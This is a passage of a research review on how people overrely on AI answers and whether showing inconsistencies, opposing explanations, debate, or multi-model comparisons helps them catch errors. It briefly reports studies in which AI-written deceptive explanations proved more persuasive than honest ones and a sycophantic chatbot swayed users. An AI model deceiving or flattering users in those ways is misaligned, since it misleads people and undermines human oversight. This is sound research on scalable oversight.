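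People who saw the second model's objection accepted significantly fewer of the eight wrong verdicts than people who saw a single explanation (p < .001). They also accepted fewer than people who saw arguments for and against from the same model (p = .009), which suggests the effect didn't come only from having more to read. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

If participants had only become more distrustful, their accuracy would have fallen, as Reingold and colleagues argue, but only slightly, because the model was right on just 60% of these reviews. If the objection made people 20 percentage points less likely to accept any verdict, right or wrong, they would lose an average of 2.4 correct decisions on the 12 right verdicts and gain 1.6 on the 8 wrong ones. That net loss of 0.8 of a review, or 4 points of accuracy, is hard to detect with about 45 people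 per group. At the first model's usual accuracy of 87%, the same distrust would lower participants' accuracy by about 15 points.

Another 45 people judged the reviews without help and were right 61% of the time. Participants who saw the second model's objection agreed with the first model about as often as these people, who never saw its verdicts. The objection seems to have cancelled out the first model's advice, so participants relied on their own judgement. This did little harm here because people were about as accurate as the model on these reviews, but it would do more harm with a model much more accurate than its users.

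The two models disagreed on only 10% of the reviews available for testing, and the researchers chose the 20 from these. In ordinary use, an objection would therefore have been rare and might have been a useful warning. The experiment couldn't test this because everyone in that group saw an objection to every verdict.

Reingold and colleagues also developed ways to create an objection where none exists. In one, they added the review being judged to the training data with the opposite verdict, then trained a new model. With only 160 training reviews, the new model gave the opposite verdict 98.7% of the time and was still right on 78% of other reviews. This makes an opposing explanation available for almost any answer, so users lose whatever they could have learned from objections being rare.

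### Reading both arguments before questioning the model

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants could read arguments for both answers and also find out which answer the model preferred. The researchers were studying scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They worried that people who know a model is usually right will look for reasons to agree with it.

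In the first of their two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer with a probability, questioned a version of GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, then gave a final answer and probability. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had put the questions to the model beforehand, and its answer, which they call its guess, was right for three of each participant's four questions. Before the conversation, a random half of the participants read an argument from the model for each answer.

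The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. Between their initial and final answers, participants who read the arguments roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's guess, while those who did not read them raised the odds about fivefold. But the predicted benefits did not appear. People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and their improvement from initial to final answer was not significantly greater. Accepting the model's guess every time would have been right 75% of the time.

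The researchers also predicted that the arguments would help people distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, increasing the difference between how far they moved towards each. The test for this interaction was not significant (p = .48). In an analysis the researchers had not planned, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate when the guess was wrong (p < .001), and the researchers saw no matching loss when it was right. If accuracy did not change at all on right guesses, the four-point difference in overall accuracy would amount to about 16 points on the quarter of questions with wrong guesses.

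These results are compatible because they measure different things. Participants counted as correct if they gave the right answer a probability above 50%. Someone who moved from 90% to 70% confidence in a right guess would still be correct, while someone who moved from 60% to 40% confidence in a wrong one would go from wrong to right. A general loss of confidence in the model could therefore prevent some errors without making many right answers wrong. This loss of confidence is a drawback if the stated probabilities matter, because the group with arguments did significantly worse on the Brier score, a standard measure of their accuracy. The exploratory result is promising, but it comes from one wrong guess per participant and needs a test planned in advance.

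Across both groups, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 cases where the guess was wrong, often because of their conversations with the model. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation and did not openly contradict itself afterwards. In 40 others, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model, worked out the answer by approaching the question in several ways, or both. The contradictions were natural inconsistencies, caused by the model's unstable knowledge. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail with a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

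### Whether the wrong side is harder to argue

The same assumption underlies debate, a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Its proponents expect that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

A quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, offers some support. A persuader argued for one of two answers in a live chat. When the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, people chose its answer 88.6% of the time if it was right and 45.7% if it was wrong. For human persuaders with a financial incentive, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Part of the gap between right and wrong answers must come from what people already knew. Claude's advantage over humans was also larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for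 right ones (3.5 points). If better persuaders gain more when arguing for wrong answers, opposing explanations could become less useful as models improve.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. In its experiment, 1,192 people judged either headlines or trivia statements. About half read GPT-3's explanations of why these were true or false, and the rest saw only a verdict. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, although people found them less credible when the reasons did not logically support the verdict. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, which may have removed some of the failures that helped readers in Si and colleagues' study. At least one of the published examples is also mislabeled. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as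 true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so people who believed that explanation were right.

Full debates test opposing arguments more directly, because each side can answer the other. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

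Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.5 and little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. Since the debate group started below 50%, some of its gain could have come from people becoming unsure and guessing. The 9-point difference between the groups' final scores could also be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 100 people.

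Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they had language models judge the debates instead. In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the panels combined different models. The judges were told to start from a particular belief, so it is unclear how much these results apply to people.

In both experiments with people, the researchers assigned the single adviser to the wrong side about half the time. Real models are usually right more often than that, so the comparison favoured debate. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when the adviser argued for the wrong one. At those rates, debate would lead to more correct judgements than a single adviser only if the adviser was right less than about 70% of the time.

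## Interfaces that show where answers differ

Pairs of opposing explanations give people more to read, and even three responses seem hard to compare. Software can compare answers and show where they conflict. Researchers have built several such systems and companies have begun to offer their own, but most of the evidence is users' opinions of the display, not counts of the errors they caught.

### RELIC checks each claim against other samples

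Before designing the tool described in *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) watched five people check facts by generating text repeatedly. Participants generated up to five samples per question, and one said that even with ten, they would pick three at random. Four also looked at the probabilities of individual tokens, but these were hard to interpret, since a low probability might only reflect a choice between equivalent wordings, such as "footballer" and "football player".

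RELIC displays one response and uses other samples to check it. For a prompt about the footballer Rodrigo Hernández, it works as follows:

1. Draw about 20 responses to the same prompt and choose one to display.
2. Split the displayed response into short claims, such as "Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish".
3. Turn each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
4. Use a small question-answering model to look for the answer in every sample. It might find "Spanish" in one, "from Spain" in another, "Portuguese" in a third and nothing in a fourth.
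5. Group the answers that imply each other, then classify each group as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither.

The last step resembles the grouping in semantic entropy, but RELIC applies it to individual claims. A long response can be right about someone's profession and wrong about their birthplace, so users would not know which part to doubt from one score for the whole text.

The interface places a small bar above each keyword. Blue shows samples that support the keyword, orange shows samples that contradict it, and empty space shows samples that don't mention it. Clicking on a keyword opens a list of alternatives, and users can then read the sentences those alternatives came from. Users can also select a phrase that has no bar, or edit the text and get new bars.

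Separating orange from empty space is a good idea, because leaving out a detail isn't a contradiction.

### What ten users did with RELIC

Ten people used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic lawn flamingo. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, had written it. One participant kept the birth year 1936 because more than half of the samples supported it. The samples also largely agreed that Featherstone was born in Leominster, Massachusetts, but the participant noticed Worcester, another city in the state, among the alternatives and in the name of a school. He shortened the claim to "born in Massachusetts". Featherstone was born in Worcester, so reading the alternatives helped him avoid an error that the bars alone would have supported.

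Some participants deleted any claim that most samples left out, while others kept such claims if nothing contradicted them. One enjoyed editing the text until the orange bars turned blue, which is worrying because an edit that agrees with more samples isn't necessarily more accurate.

Participants gave RELIC an average of 5.7 for ease of use and 5.9 for enjoyment on seven-point scales, but only 4.6 for how confident they felt using it. All ten said they would never deliberately ask ChatGPT the same question several times and compare the responses, but were more willing to look at other samples in RELIC. This is fair evidence that RELIC makes comparison less tedious.

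Cheng and colleagues also write that their study shows RELIC helps users better verify text, but the study did not measure this. It had no comparison group that checked the biography with an ordinary interface, and the researchers did not report how many false statements participants caught or how many true ones they deleted. They say they plan to study how displayed consistency affects decisions.

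They did test the underlying signal without users. The share of supporting samples separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.856 for InstructGPT's biographies and 0.764 for ChatGPT's. However, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) caution in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that such methods detect consistency, not correctness.

### Tools that keep all the text on screen

RELIC hides most of what the model wrote unless the user asks for it. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) instead presents ways to read tens or hundreds of complete responses. The researchers first interviewed eight people who worked with language models, including doctors and start-up founders. All eight inspected outputs by hand, and one founder had printed out a thousand of them.

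Users can easily miss important differences in a large amount of similar text, so the tools highlight exact phrases that responses share, or words that are unique to some of them. Another feature finds sentences with similar wording in similar positions, and can colour them in a grid or list them together with the repeated parts greyed out. The researchers chose not to summarise the responses because a summary would limit which differences users could notice.

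A study with 24 people compared these features with a plain list of responses. Participants rewrote emails and looked for differences between models, using 9 to 50 responses at a time. Gero and colleagues report that the features made these tasks easier, including some that participants had considered too difficult. Neither task involved finding false statements, so the study can't show whether the highlights reduce overreliance.

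Highlighting differences in wording would also work unevenly for that purpose. It would make two different birth years stand out in otherwise identical sentences, but it could equally emphasise the synonyms "soccer player" and "footballer". A later tool, *Evalet*, compares fragments of responses by their function instead of displaying only whole texts. *Evalet* (2025) presents the tool as a way to study model behaviour.

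### Marking contradictions inside one response

Kim and colleagues suggest a tool that highlights contradictions within a response. It would need only the response the user is already reading, but it could help only when that response contradicts itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did in their study. If highlighting had led every participant to reject those three answers, participants would still have accepted about 62% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation, down from 80%.

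Software can find inconsistencies that people miss. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started with summaries in which human annotators had marked 1,627 inconsistencies. It then prompted a language model to list as many potential inconsistencies as possible, even if many were wrong, and had people review the suggestions. The total rose to 2,131, so the first annotators had missed at least 24% of the inconsistencies now in the collection.

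The researchers had people review the model's work because they expected it to introduce many false inconsistencies on its own. In a consumer product, the user would have to do this review. The annotators were also building a dataset by comparing summaries with their sources, so their results don't show how highlights would affect someone deciding whether to accept an answer.

### Explaining conflicts in words

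A highlight shows where two statements conflict but not why the conflict matters. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) developed CLUE, a system that writes explanations of what makes a model unsure about a claim. The explanations describe conflicts between the claim and the evidence, or between two pieces of evidence. These are not inconsistencies in the model's own statements, but they pose the same problem of how to present a disagreement.

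CLUE calculates a model's uncertainty from the probabilities the model gives to the evidence supporting a claim, refuting it or being neutral. It then finds related phrases in the claim and the evidence using the model's attention weights, which link words in the input. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the original model receives the three most important pairs and explains how they affect its certainty.

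Twelve people ranked sets of three explanations, two from different versions of CLUE and one from a plain prompt. Sun and colleagues report that CLUE came first for overall quality 68% of the time, and the plain prompt 33%. The 68% appears to combine both versions, in which case random choices would have put CLUE first about 67% of the time. The average ranks for overall quality were also close, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions and 1.97 for the plain prompt, where lower is better.

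The explanations reflected the model's uncertainty only loosely. The researchers inserted random words into the input and tested whether explanations tended to mention the words that changed the uncertainty most. For the model whose explanations people ranked, the correlation was at most 0.10. Explanations from the plain prompt had slightly negative correlations.

### Whether these explanations changed decisions

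In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested CLUE's explanations with 208 people, who each judged a model's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty percentage, and could open the two evidence documents. A third also read a CLUE explanation, another third read an explanation of why the model had reached its verdict, and the rest read neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

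| What came with the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| CLUE explanation of agreements and conflicts | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often participants used the verdicts or how well they distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. However, the study could have missed a modest benefit. With CLUE, the true rate of using wrong verdicts could be anywhere from 15 percentage points lower to 1 point higher than with verdict explanations, according to a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent.

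Access to the documents may have left little for CLUE to add. Across all groups, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, a far larger share than clicked links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The documents were in the same window, which probably helped. But participants who read explanations were less likely to open every document (55% with CLUE, 57% with verdict explanations and 83% with no explanation), so a written account of a conflict can partly replace reading the evidence.

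Participants rated CLUE's explanations as more helpful than no explanation (3.80 versus 3.32 out of 5). If people can find a display helpful without making measurably different decisions, RELIC's good ratings are only weak evidence that it prevents errors.

One of the explanations also shows how a description can create a conflict. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the evidence included a headline denying that a professor had said this. CLUE listed the headline as contradicting the claim. It then listed the headline's words about never generating the energy as agreeing with the claim, which supposedly made the model less certain. A participant who read CLUE explanations said they found the AI "very contradictory and confused" on some claims.

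### Products that ask several models

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a feature called Model Council that sends a question to three models at once. Its launch text on Product Hunt, *Model Council in Perplexity*, says that another model then merges the results, "highlighting consensus and conflicts for a higher-confidence answer". The news site CIOL reports that the merging model resolves conflicts where possible and shows where the answers differ. *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* notes that only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use the feature at launch.

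Microsoft has a feature with the same name in Researcher, a tool in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes long reports. According to Microsoft's help page, a GPT agent and a Claude agent research the same question separately. Users get both reports in full, plus a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what appears in only one of them. A third model writes this summary, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade*. On the help page, Microsoft describes the feature as part of an early-access programme and says users can choose an output "with higher confidence".

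Users who leave Researcher on its automatic setting get a different feature called Critique, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026), which covered the launch of both features in March. GPT drafts a report and Claude improves it (Microsoft, *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*). This may remove errors, but users see a single revised report and cannot compare the models' answers side by side.

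Microsoft announced that Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system previously reported on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. That result concerns the quality of Critique's reports and does not show that Model Council helps people notice errors. The two companies' promises of higher confidence do not show this either.

Higher confidence could be harmful when the models share a mistake. People may follow advice more readily when assessments agree, as Mishra and colleagues found with car prices, but two research agents might agree on an error because they found the same inaccurate web page.

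### What the designs cost in computation and reading

| Design | What the user sees | Extra computation and waiting | Reading effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELIC | One response with bars above keywords | About 20 samples, then a search of each sample for every claim | Low at first, but grows with each keyword the user opens |
| Gero and colleagues' tools | Every response in full, with highlights | Tens or hundreds of responses | High, though highlights make skimming easier |
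| Proposed contradiction highlighter | One response with conflicting statements marked | At least one check of the finished response | Low, since the user compares a few statements |
| CLUE | A verdict, a certainty percentage and a written explanation | About 2 seconds added to 15 | Moderate, and higher if the user opens the evidence |
| Perplexity's Model Council | A merged answer with agreements and conflicts marked | Three models, then another to merge their answers | Low if the user reads only the merged answer |
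| Microsoft's Model Council | Two full reports and a summary | Two research reports, then a comparison | High if the user reads both reports |

The computation RELIC needs grows quickly with the length of the text. ChatGPT's biographies in the test contained about 35 claims each, so checking one biography against 20 samples takes about 700 searches. Small models can do these searches, and a system can generate the samples in parallel, so users need not wait 20 times as long as they would for one answer. When one user selected a phrase without a bar, RELIC took about two seconds to suggest a question and a few more to find the answers.

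Drawing fewer samples would avoid most of the computation. For InstructGPT's biographies, three additional samples gave an AUROC above 0.80, not far below the 0.856 with 20.

CLUE is much cheaper because it doesn't need repeated samples. GPT-4o's labels cost about $0.003 per claim, and nearly all of the 17 seconds goes into writing the explanation. But CLUE needs access to the model's internal attention weights, so an outside developer couldn't run it on a commercial model whose provider keeps them private.

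In both versions of Model Council, the user has to wait for the slowest model and then for the comparison. The wait matters less for a research report than for a quick factual question.

### Missed conflicts and false alarms

All these designs can fail to mark an error, but some give the user a better chance of finding it. With Gero and colleagues' tools, an overlooked difference is still on the screen. Microsoft's version of Model Council keeps both reports, so a careful reader can find what the summary left out. A merged answer is riskier, because the model that combines the responses might choose the wrong one where they conflict.

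RELIC can make a consistent error look well supported. The false claims with the most support from other samples included statements that the actor Chadwick Boseman was born in 1977 (it was 1976) and that the footballer Mauro Icardi still played for Inter Milan. A user who saw mostly blue in the bars above these claims would have more reason to believe them than a user who saw no bars.

False alarms are also common. On average, only 62.5% of samples supported a true claim in ChatGPT's biographies, so even an accurate biography would show many gaps or orange bars. CLUE makes mistakes of this kind too. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs of phrases and found that GPT-4o had labelled 21 incorrectly, and 13 of those mistakes reached the explanations. In 12 of the 21, GPT-4o had called phrases unrelated when they agreed, often because CLUE had cut one short (for example, "D" instead of "vitamin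 D").

Deciding which differences are harmless requires some standard for when two responses mean the same thing. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) tested automatic measures against users' judgements, using 14,880 comparisons in which 2,976 people rated the similarity of responses to 100 prompts. If an interface's standard differs from its users' judgements, it will mark differences they consider trivial, and they may start to ignore the marks.

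Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can put many of its marks on right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A quarter of the explanations for its wrong answers contain contradictions, as in Kim and colleagues' materials, and none of the explanations for its right answers do. The detector finds 90% of the contradictions and also marks 5% of the explanations that contain none. On average, it would mark about five wrong answers and four right ones, so 43% of its marks would be on right answers. Of the unmarked answers, 84% would be right, compared with 80% of all answers, so a missing mark should reassure users very little. If the model were right 95% of the time, 78% of the marks would be on right answers.

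## What is lost when the answer was right

Marking a right answer does harm only if the user then rejects it. Few experiments have measured how often this happens, but simple arithmetic shows how large the loss can be before it outweighs the gain from rejecting wrong answers.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

Take questions with two possible answers and any display that shows users an inconsistency, such as a highlighted contradiction or a second response that disagrees. Of the answers that carry the display, let *p* be the share that are right. Suppose the display lowers acceptance of wrong answers by *W* percentage points and acceptance of right ones by *C* points. Users who reject a wrong answer end up right, which adds (1 − *p*)*W* points to their accuracy. Users who reject a right answer end up wrong, which subtracts *pC*. On these questions,

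change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*W* − *pC*

The change is zero when *p* = *W*/(*W* + *C*). The display helps when *p* is lower and does harm when *p* is higher.

*p* is the model's accuracy on the answers that get the display, which can differ from its overall accuracy unless every answer gets it. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and 25% of the explanations for its wrong answers contradict themselves, as in the materials of Kim and colleagues. If 5% of the explanations for its right answers also contradict themselves, *p* is 44% for answers with contradictory explanations. If 20% do, which their 12 examples can't rule out, *p* is 76%.

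*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also argues that reliance rates alone are a poor measure of risk. It multiplies how often people rely on confidently worded answers by how often a model words wrong answers confidently. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers 13.6 points less often when the explanation contradicted itself. Nobody knows the corresponding drop for right answers. If *W* is 13.6, inconsistencies help users overall only if *C* is below 13.6 points when *p* is 50%, about 9 when it is 60%, and 1.5 when it is 90%. For the two values of *p* in the example above, 44% and 76%, the limits are about 17 and 4 points.

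The result is worse if both drops are equal. In the Nobel laureate experiment, a dissenting passage reduced switching to right and to wrong answers by about 25 points each. In the invented example with three samples, the majority answer was right 61.4% of the time after a split. If both figures held, showing the split would lower users' accuracy on those questions by about 5.7 points. These calculations are only illustrations, since they combine numbers from different studies and examples. The 25 points also apply only to people who started with a different answer, so the drop among all users would probably be smaller.

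If a display of inconsistencies makes users follow right and wrong answers less often by the same amount, it helps only when the answers shown with it are right less than half the time. But if software could identify such answers to two-option questions, it should give the other answer instead. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats how often people follow an AI as a separate problem from how well they tell its good advice from its bad. An equal drop for right and wrong answers changes only how often people follow the AI.

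### Second opinions on every question

The most direct evidence on this loss comes from three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?*, by Lu, Wang and Yin. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI classifier that was right on 15 of them. Neither the classifier's advice nor the second opinions included reasons, so when the two disagreed, participants saw only conflicting verdicts.

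In the first experiment, with 428 people, one group saw only the AI's verdicts. The other three groups also saw another person's verdict on every review, which agreed with the AI's on about 77%, 51% or 30% of reviews, depending on the group. All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, people accepted its wrong verdicts 12.0 points less often and its right ones 6.1 points less often than people who saw only the AI's verdicts.

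Everyone saw a second opinion on every review, so *p* was 75%, the classifier's accuracy, and the loss, though smaller than the gain, applied to three times as many reviews. The gain added 3.0 points to overall accuracy and the loss took away 4.6, for a net fall of about 1.6. At these rates, second opinions would have helped only if the classifier had been right less than 66% of the time. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, and they suggest that the overall effect depends on how accurate the AI is.

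An interface could instead have shown only the second opinions that disagreed with the AI. The second opinions with the highest rate of agreement disagreed on about 18% of the reviews the AI had got right and 40% of those it had got wrong. But the AI was right so much more often than wrong that 57% of these disagreements were with correct verdicts. The opinions with the lowest rate of agreement disagreed on 69% of correct verdicts and 73% of wrong ones, so their disagreement was almost no help in telling which verdicts were wrong.

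The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of a second opinion mattered. The researchers drew the second opinions from the same pool but attributed them to another person for some participants and to another AI model for others. The source made no significant difference. Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two. One of these two groups believed that the opinions came from a second AI, which usually agreed with the first. This condition most closely matches a product that compares several models, and the group's overreliance did not fall significantly.

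The participants may have been less careful than people with a real decision to make. The median participant in the first experiment finished in under three minutes. Getting through all 20 reviews in that time, at 280 to 300 words each, would mean reading nearly 2,000 words a minute, so most people must have skimmed. Someone who hasn't read the review can only react to the verdicts, and is likely to doubt right and wrong ones alike.

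### Warnings on a language model's advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of error in people given advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered two difficult five-option reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered once alone and again after seeing the advice, which was right about half the time on the reasoning questions.

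One group saw plain advice, a second saw a reminder to verify the information, and a third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw only the reasoning, with the explicit answer removed. The highlighting is the closest of these to showing disagreement across samples, because another sample might well have used a different word in place of an improbable one.

The table shows how often participants switched to the advice on the reasoning questions if they had started with a different answer.

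| What participants saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Advice with a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced switching to wrong advice by 18 percentage points and to right advice by 14. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the second is too large to ignore. On two-option questions, their effects on accuracy would cancel out if 56% of the advice that users initially disagreed with was right. With five options, this percentage is lower, because people who reject wrong advice may keep another wrong answer. If 40% of those people had the right answer, the percentage would be about 34%.

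In the jar task, highlighting reduced the share of participants who fully adopted helpful advice from 47% to 30%, and unhelpful advice from 32% to 23%. The researchers suggest that highlighting made participants hesitate to follow advice fully. Highlighting also lowered participants' ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness.

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, although it was the same for every answer. It did so only on the two reasoning questions, which is too little evidence to conclude that a general reminder works better than pointing to particular words.

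Opposing explanations had a similar cost in Si and colleagues' experiment, where they made people less accurate on claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly.

People may also see a contradiction where there is none. To prepare for designing an interface, Mei, Liu and colleagues (*U-Lens*, 2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything doubtful in long responses. One wondered how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. If the response was about the Crab Nebula, as the dates suggest, both can be true. Astronomers recorded the exploding star in 1054 and discovered the pulsar it left behind in 1968. Someone who didn't know this could have rejected a correct account.

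### When agreement reassures

A display can also affect how people respond to answers on which it shows no conflict. When Mishra and colleagues revealed GPT-5.1's separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications, people followed its right advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but rejected its wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The change came from cases where the two assessments agreed. Because the advice was right 75% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy gain of about 2.2 percentage points. The researchers measured the same average difference, which was not statistically significant.

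Overreliance and accuracy therefore rose together. The same would often happen with samples from one model, since unanimous answers are usually right (92% of them were in the three-sample example). If agreement made users 5 percentage points more likely to accept any of these answers, their accuracy on them would rise by about 4 points. But users would also accept more consistent errors. Whether the reassurance is worth having depends on how often those errors occur and how much damage they do.

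Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment suggests that agreement among advisers can sway people more than dissent. With a single adviser, participants who had started with the right answer switched to wrong advice in 51% of cases for income, 27% for reoffending and 44% for second dates. Compared with these rates, switching was 24 to 31 points higher when three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, but only 2 to 11 points lower when one of the three dissented from a wrong majority. Switching to right advice followed a similar pattern, rising by 17 to 31 points with agreement and falling by 5 to 13 with a dissenter. Some of this may be due to differences between the cases on which advisers agreed and those on which they split.

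*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people used agreement among several AI agents as a quick cue for trust on factual tasks, with smaller and less consistent effects on questions of preference. Agreement that spread gradually could also inflate people's confidence. The paper recommends slowing users down so that they check independently before settling on an answer.

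However, agreement doesn't always reassure people. In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw a second opinion that agreed with the AI were no more likely to follow the AI than people who saw no second opinion, and they were somewhat less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Reassurance can also be useful. Gor and colleagues report that when both AI systems in their trivia tournament gave the same answer, teams that switched to it were usually right.

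When software marks only suspicious passages, readers may assume that everything else is fine, which researchers call the *implied truth effect*. A participant raised this worry about *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights fallacious arguments on web pages. The paper suggests letting people read first and showing the highlights later, but warns that readers who have already formed a belief may resist correction. It would be a mistake to assume that answers left unmarked by the hypothetical contradiction detector are right, since they were only slightly more likely to be right than answers in general.

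### After the hundredth warning

People who see many inconsistencies might come to distrust the model in general, or they might stop paying attention. Experiments that follow such users for weeks are hard to find, so there is little evidence for either possibility.

Lu and colleagues' second experiment provides tentative evidence of general distrust. Some participants saw second opinions, attributed to another AI, that usually disagreed with the first AI. In the researchers' statistical model, these participants were less likely to accept right verdicts even on reviews where the second opinion agreed. For a typical participant and review, the estimated chance of acceptance was about 55%, compared with 85% when there were no second opinions. People may have judged the AI by its overall record of disagreements. But the corresponding effect in the first experiment was much smaller and not significant,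 and neither result shows how trust changed over time.

Bo and colleagues expect their reminder to lose its effect with repetition because of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to disregard warnings that often turn out to be unfounded. Users could come to ignore marks on contradictions for the same reason. When the model was very accurate, most of the hypothetical detector's marks were on right answers, so a user who checked a few dozen would have good reason to stop checking.

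People may disregard a warning even in their first conversation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout. The more explicit banners, which disclosed that the chatbot was sycophantic, changed how people perceived it but had little effect on its influence. A single eight-turn conversation is too short to study habituation, but the finding shows that a warning people have taken in may still not affect what they do.

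### Showing it less often or on request

Designers could reduce these losses by showing inconsistencies only when the answer is likely to be wrong, which lowers *p*. Lu and colleagues suggest using the AI's confidence to decide when to show a second opinion, or showing the majority view of several advisers instead of one person's. Fewer warnings should also give users less reason to ignore them. But this approach depends on accurately estimating which answers are wrong, and looking for low confidence, like looking for disagreement, misses many errors that the model makes consistently.

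Mishra and colleagues propose showing separate assessments only when they conflict. This would remove false reassurance, but the conflicts still shown might have no effect, since showing a conflict made no difference to decisions in their experiment. They also propose explaining the conflict and telling users what it means for the system's reliability. They did not test these ideas, and Warren and colleagues' explanations of conflicts had no significant effect on decisions.

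Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, an interface that puts the passages most worth checking first and gives the user information and possible responses for each. In a test with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking, it made checking more efficient and less tiring than ordinary confidence cues did. This is encouraging evidence about how people direct their effort, but it doesn't show whether they reject fewer right answers.

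Software can also let users decide whether to see a second opinion, since they may know when they are in doubt. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, two of the three groups could click a button to see one. Only about a third of those who had the button ever used it. Among everyone who had it, underreliance still rose, and overreliance did not fall significantly.

The more hopeful result comes from 31 people who requested at least one opinion from advisers who mostly agreed with the AI. They accepted 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% among similar people who could not request opinions, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, which was not a significant difference. The 44 people who requested opinions from advisers who mostly disagreed with the AI rejected more of both its right and its wrong verdicts.

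Letting people request opinions did little to lower *p*. The 31 people requested the AI's opinion on 50.6% of the reviews it got wrong and 46.5% of those it got right. At these rates, about 73% of the opinions they requested were right, barely below the AI's usual 75%. So their better results are unlikely to come mainly from knowing when to ask. Perhaps they paid more attention to opinions they had requested, or perhaps people who ask are already more careful. The researchers matched participants on characteristics such as age and education, but these can't fully account for carefulness.

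### Adding sources and weighing harm

After a warning, users can check an answer instead of accepting or rejecting it on the spot. If they do, they can reject more wrong answers and keep the right ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources had both effects when there was no explanation. Acceptance of right answers even rose, so *C* in the formula is negative and there is a gain at any *p*. The gain would be about 7 points for a model that was right 80% of the time.

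This is a good reason to place a relevant source beside each marked inconsistency, but nobody appears to have tested the two together. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study did not click links significantly more often when an explanation contradicted itself, so a link alone may not be enough. An interface might have to show the relevant passage from the source next to the conflicting statements.

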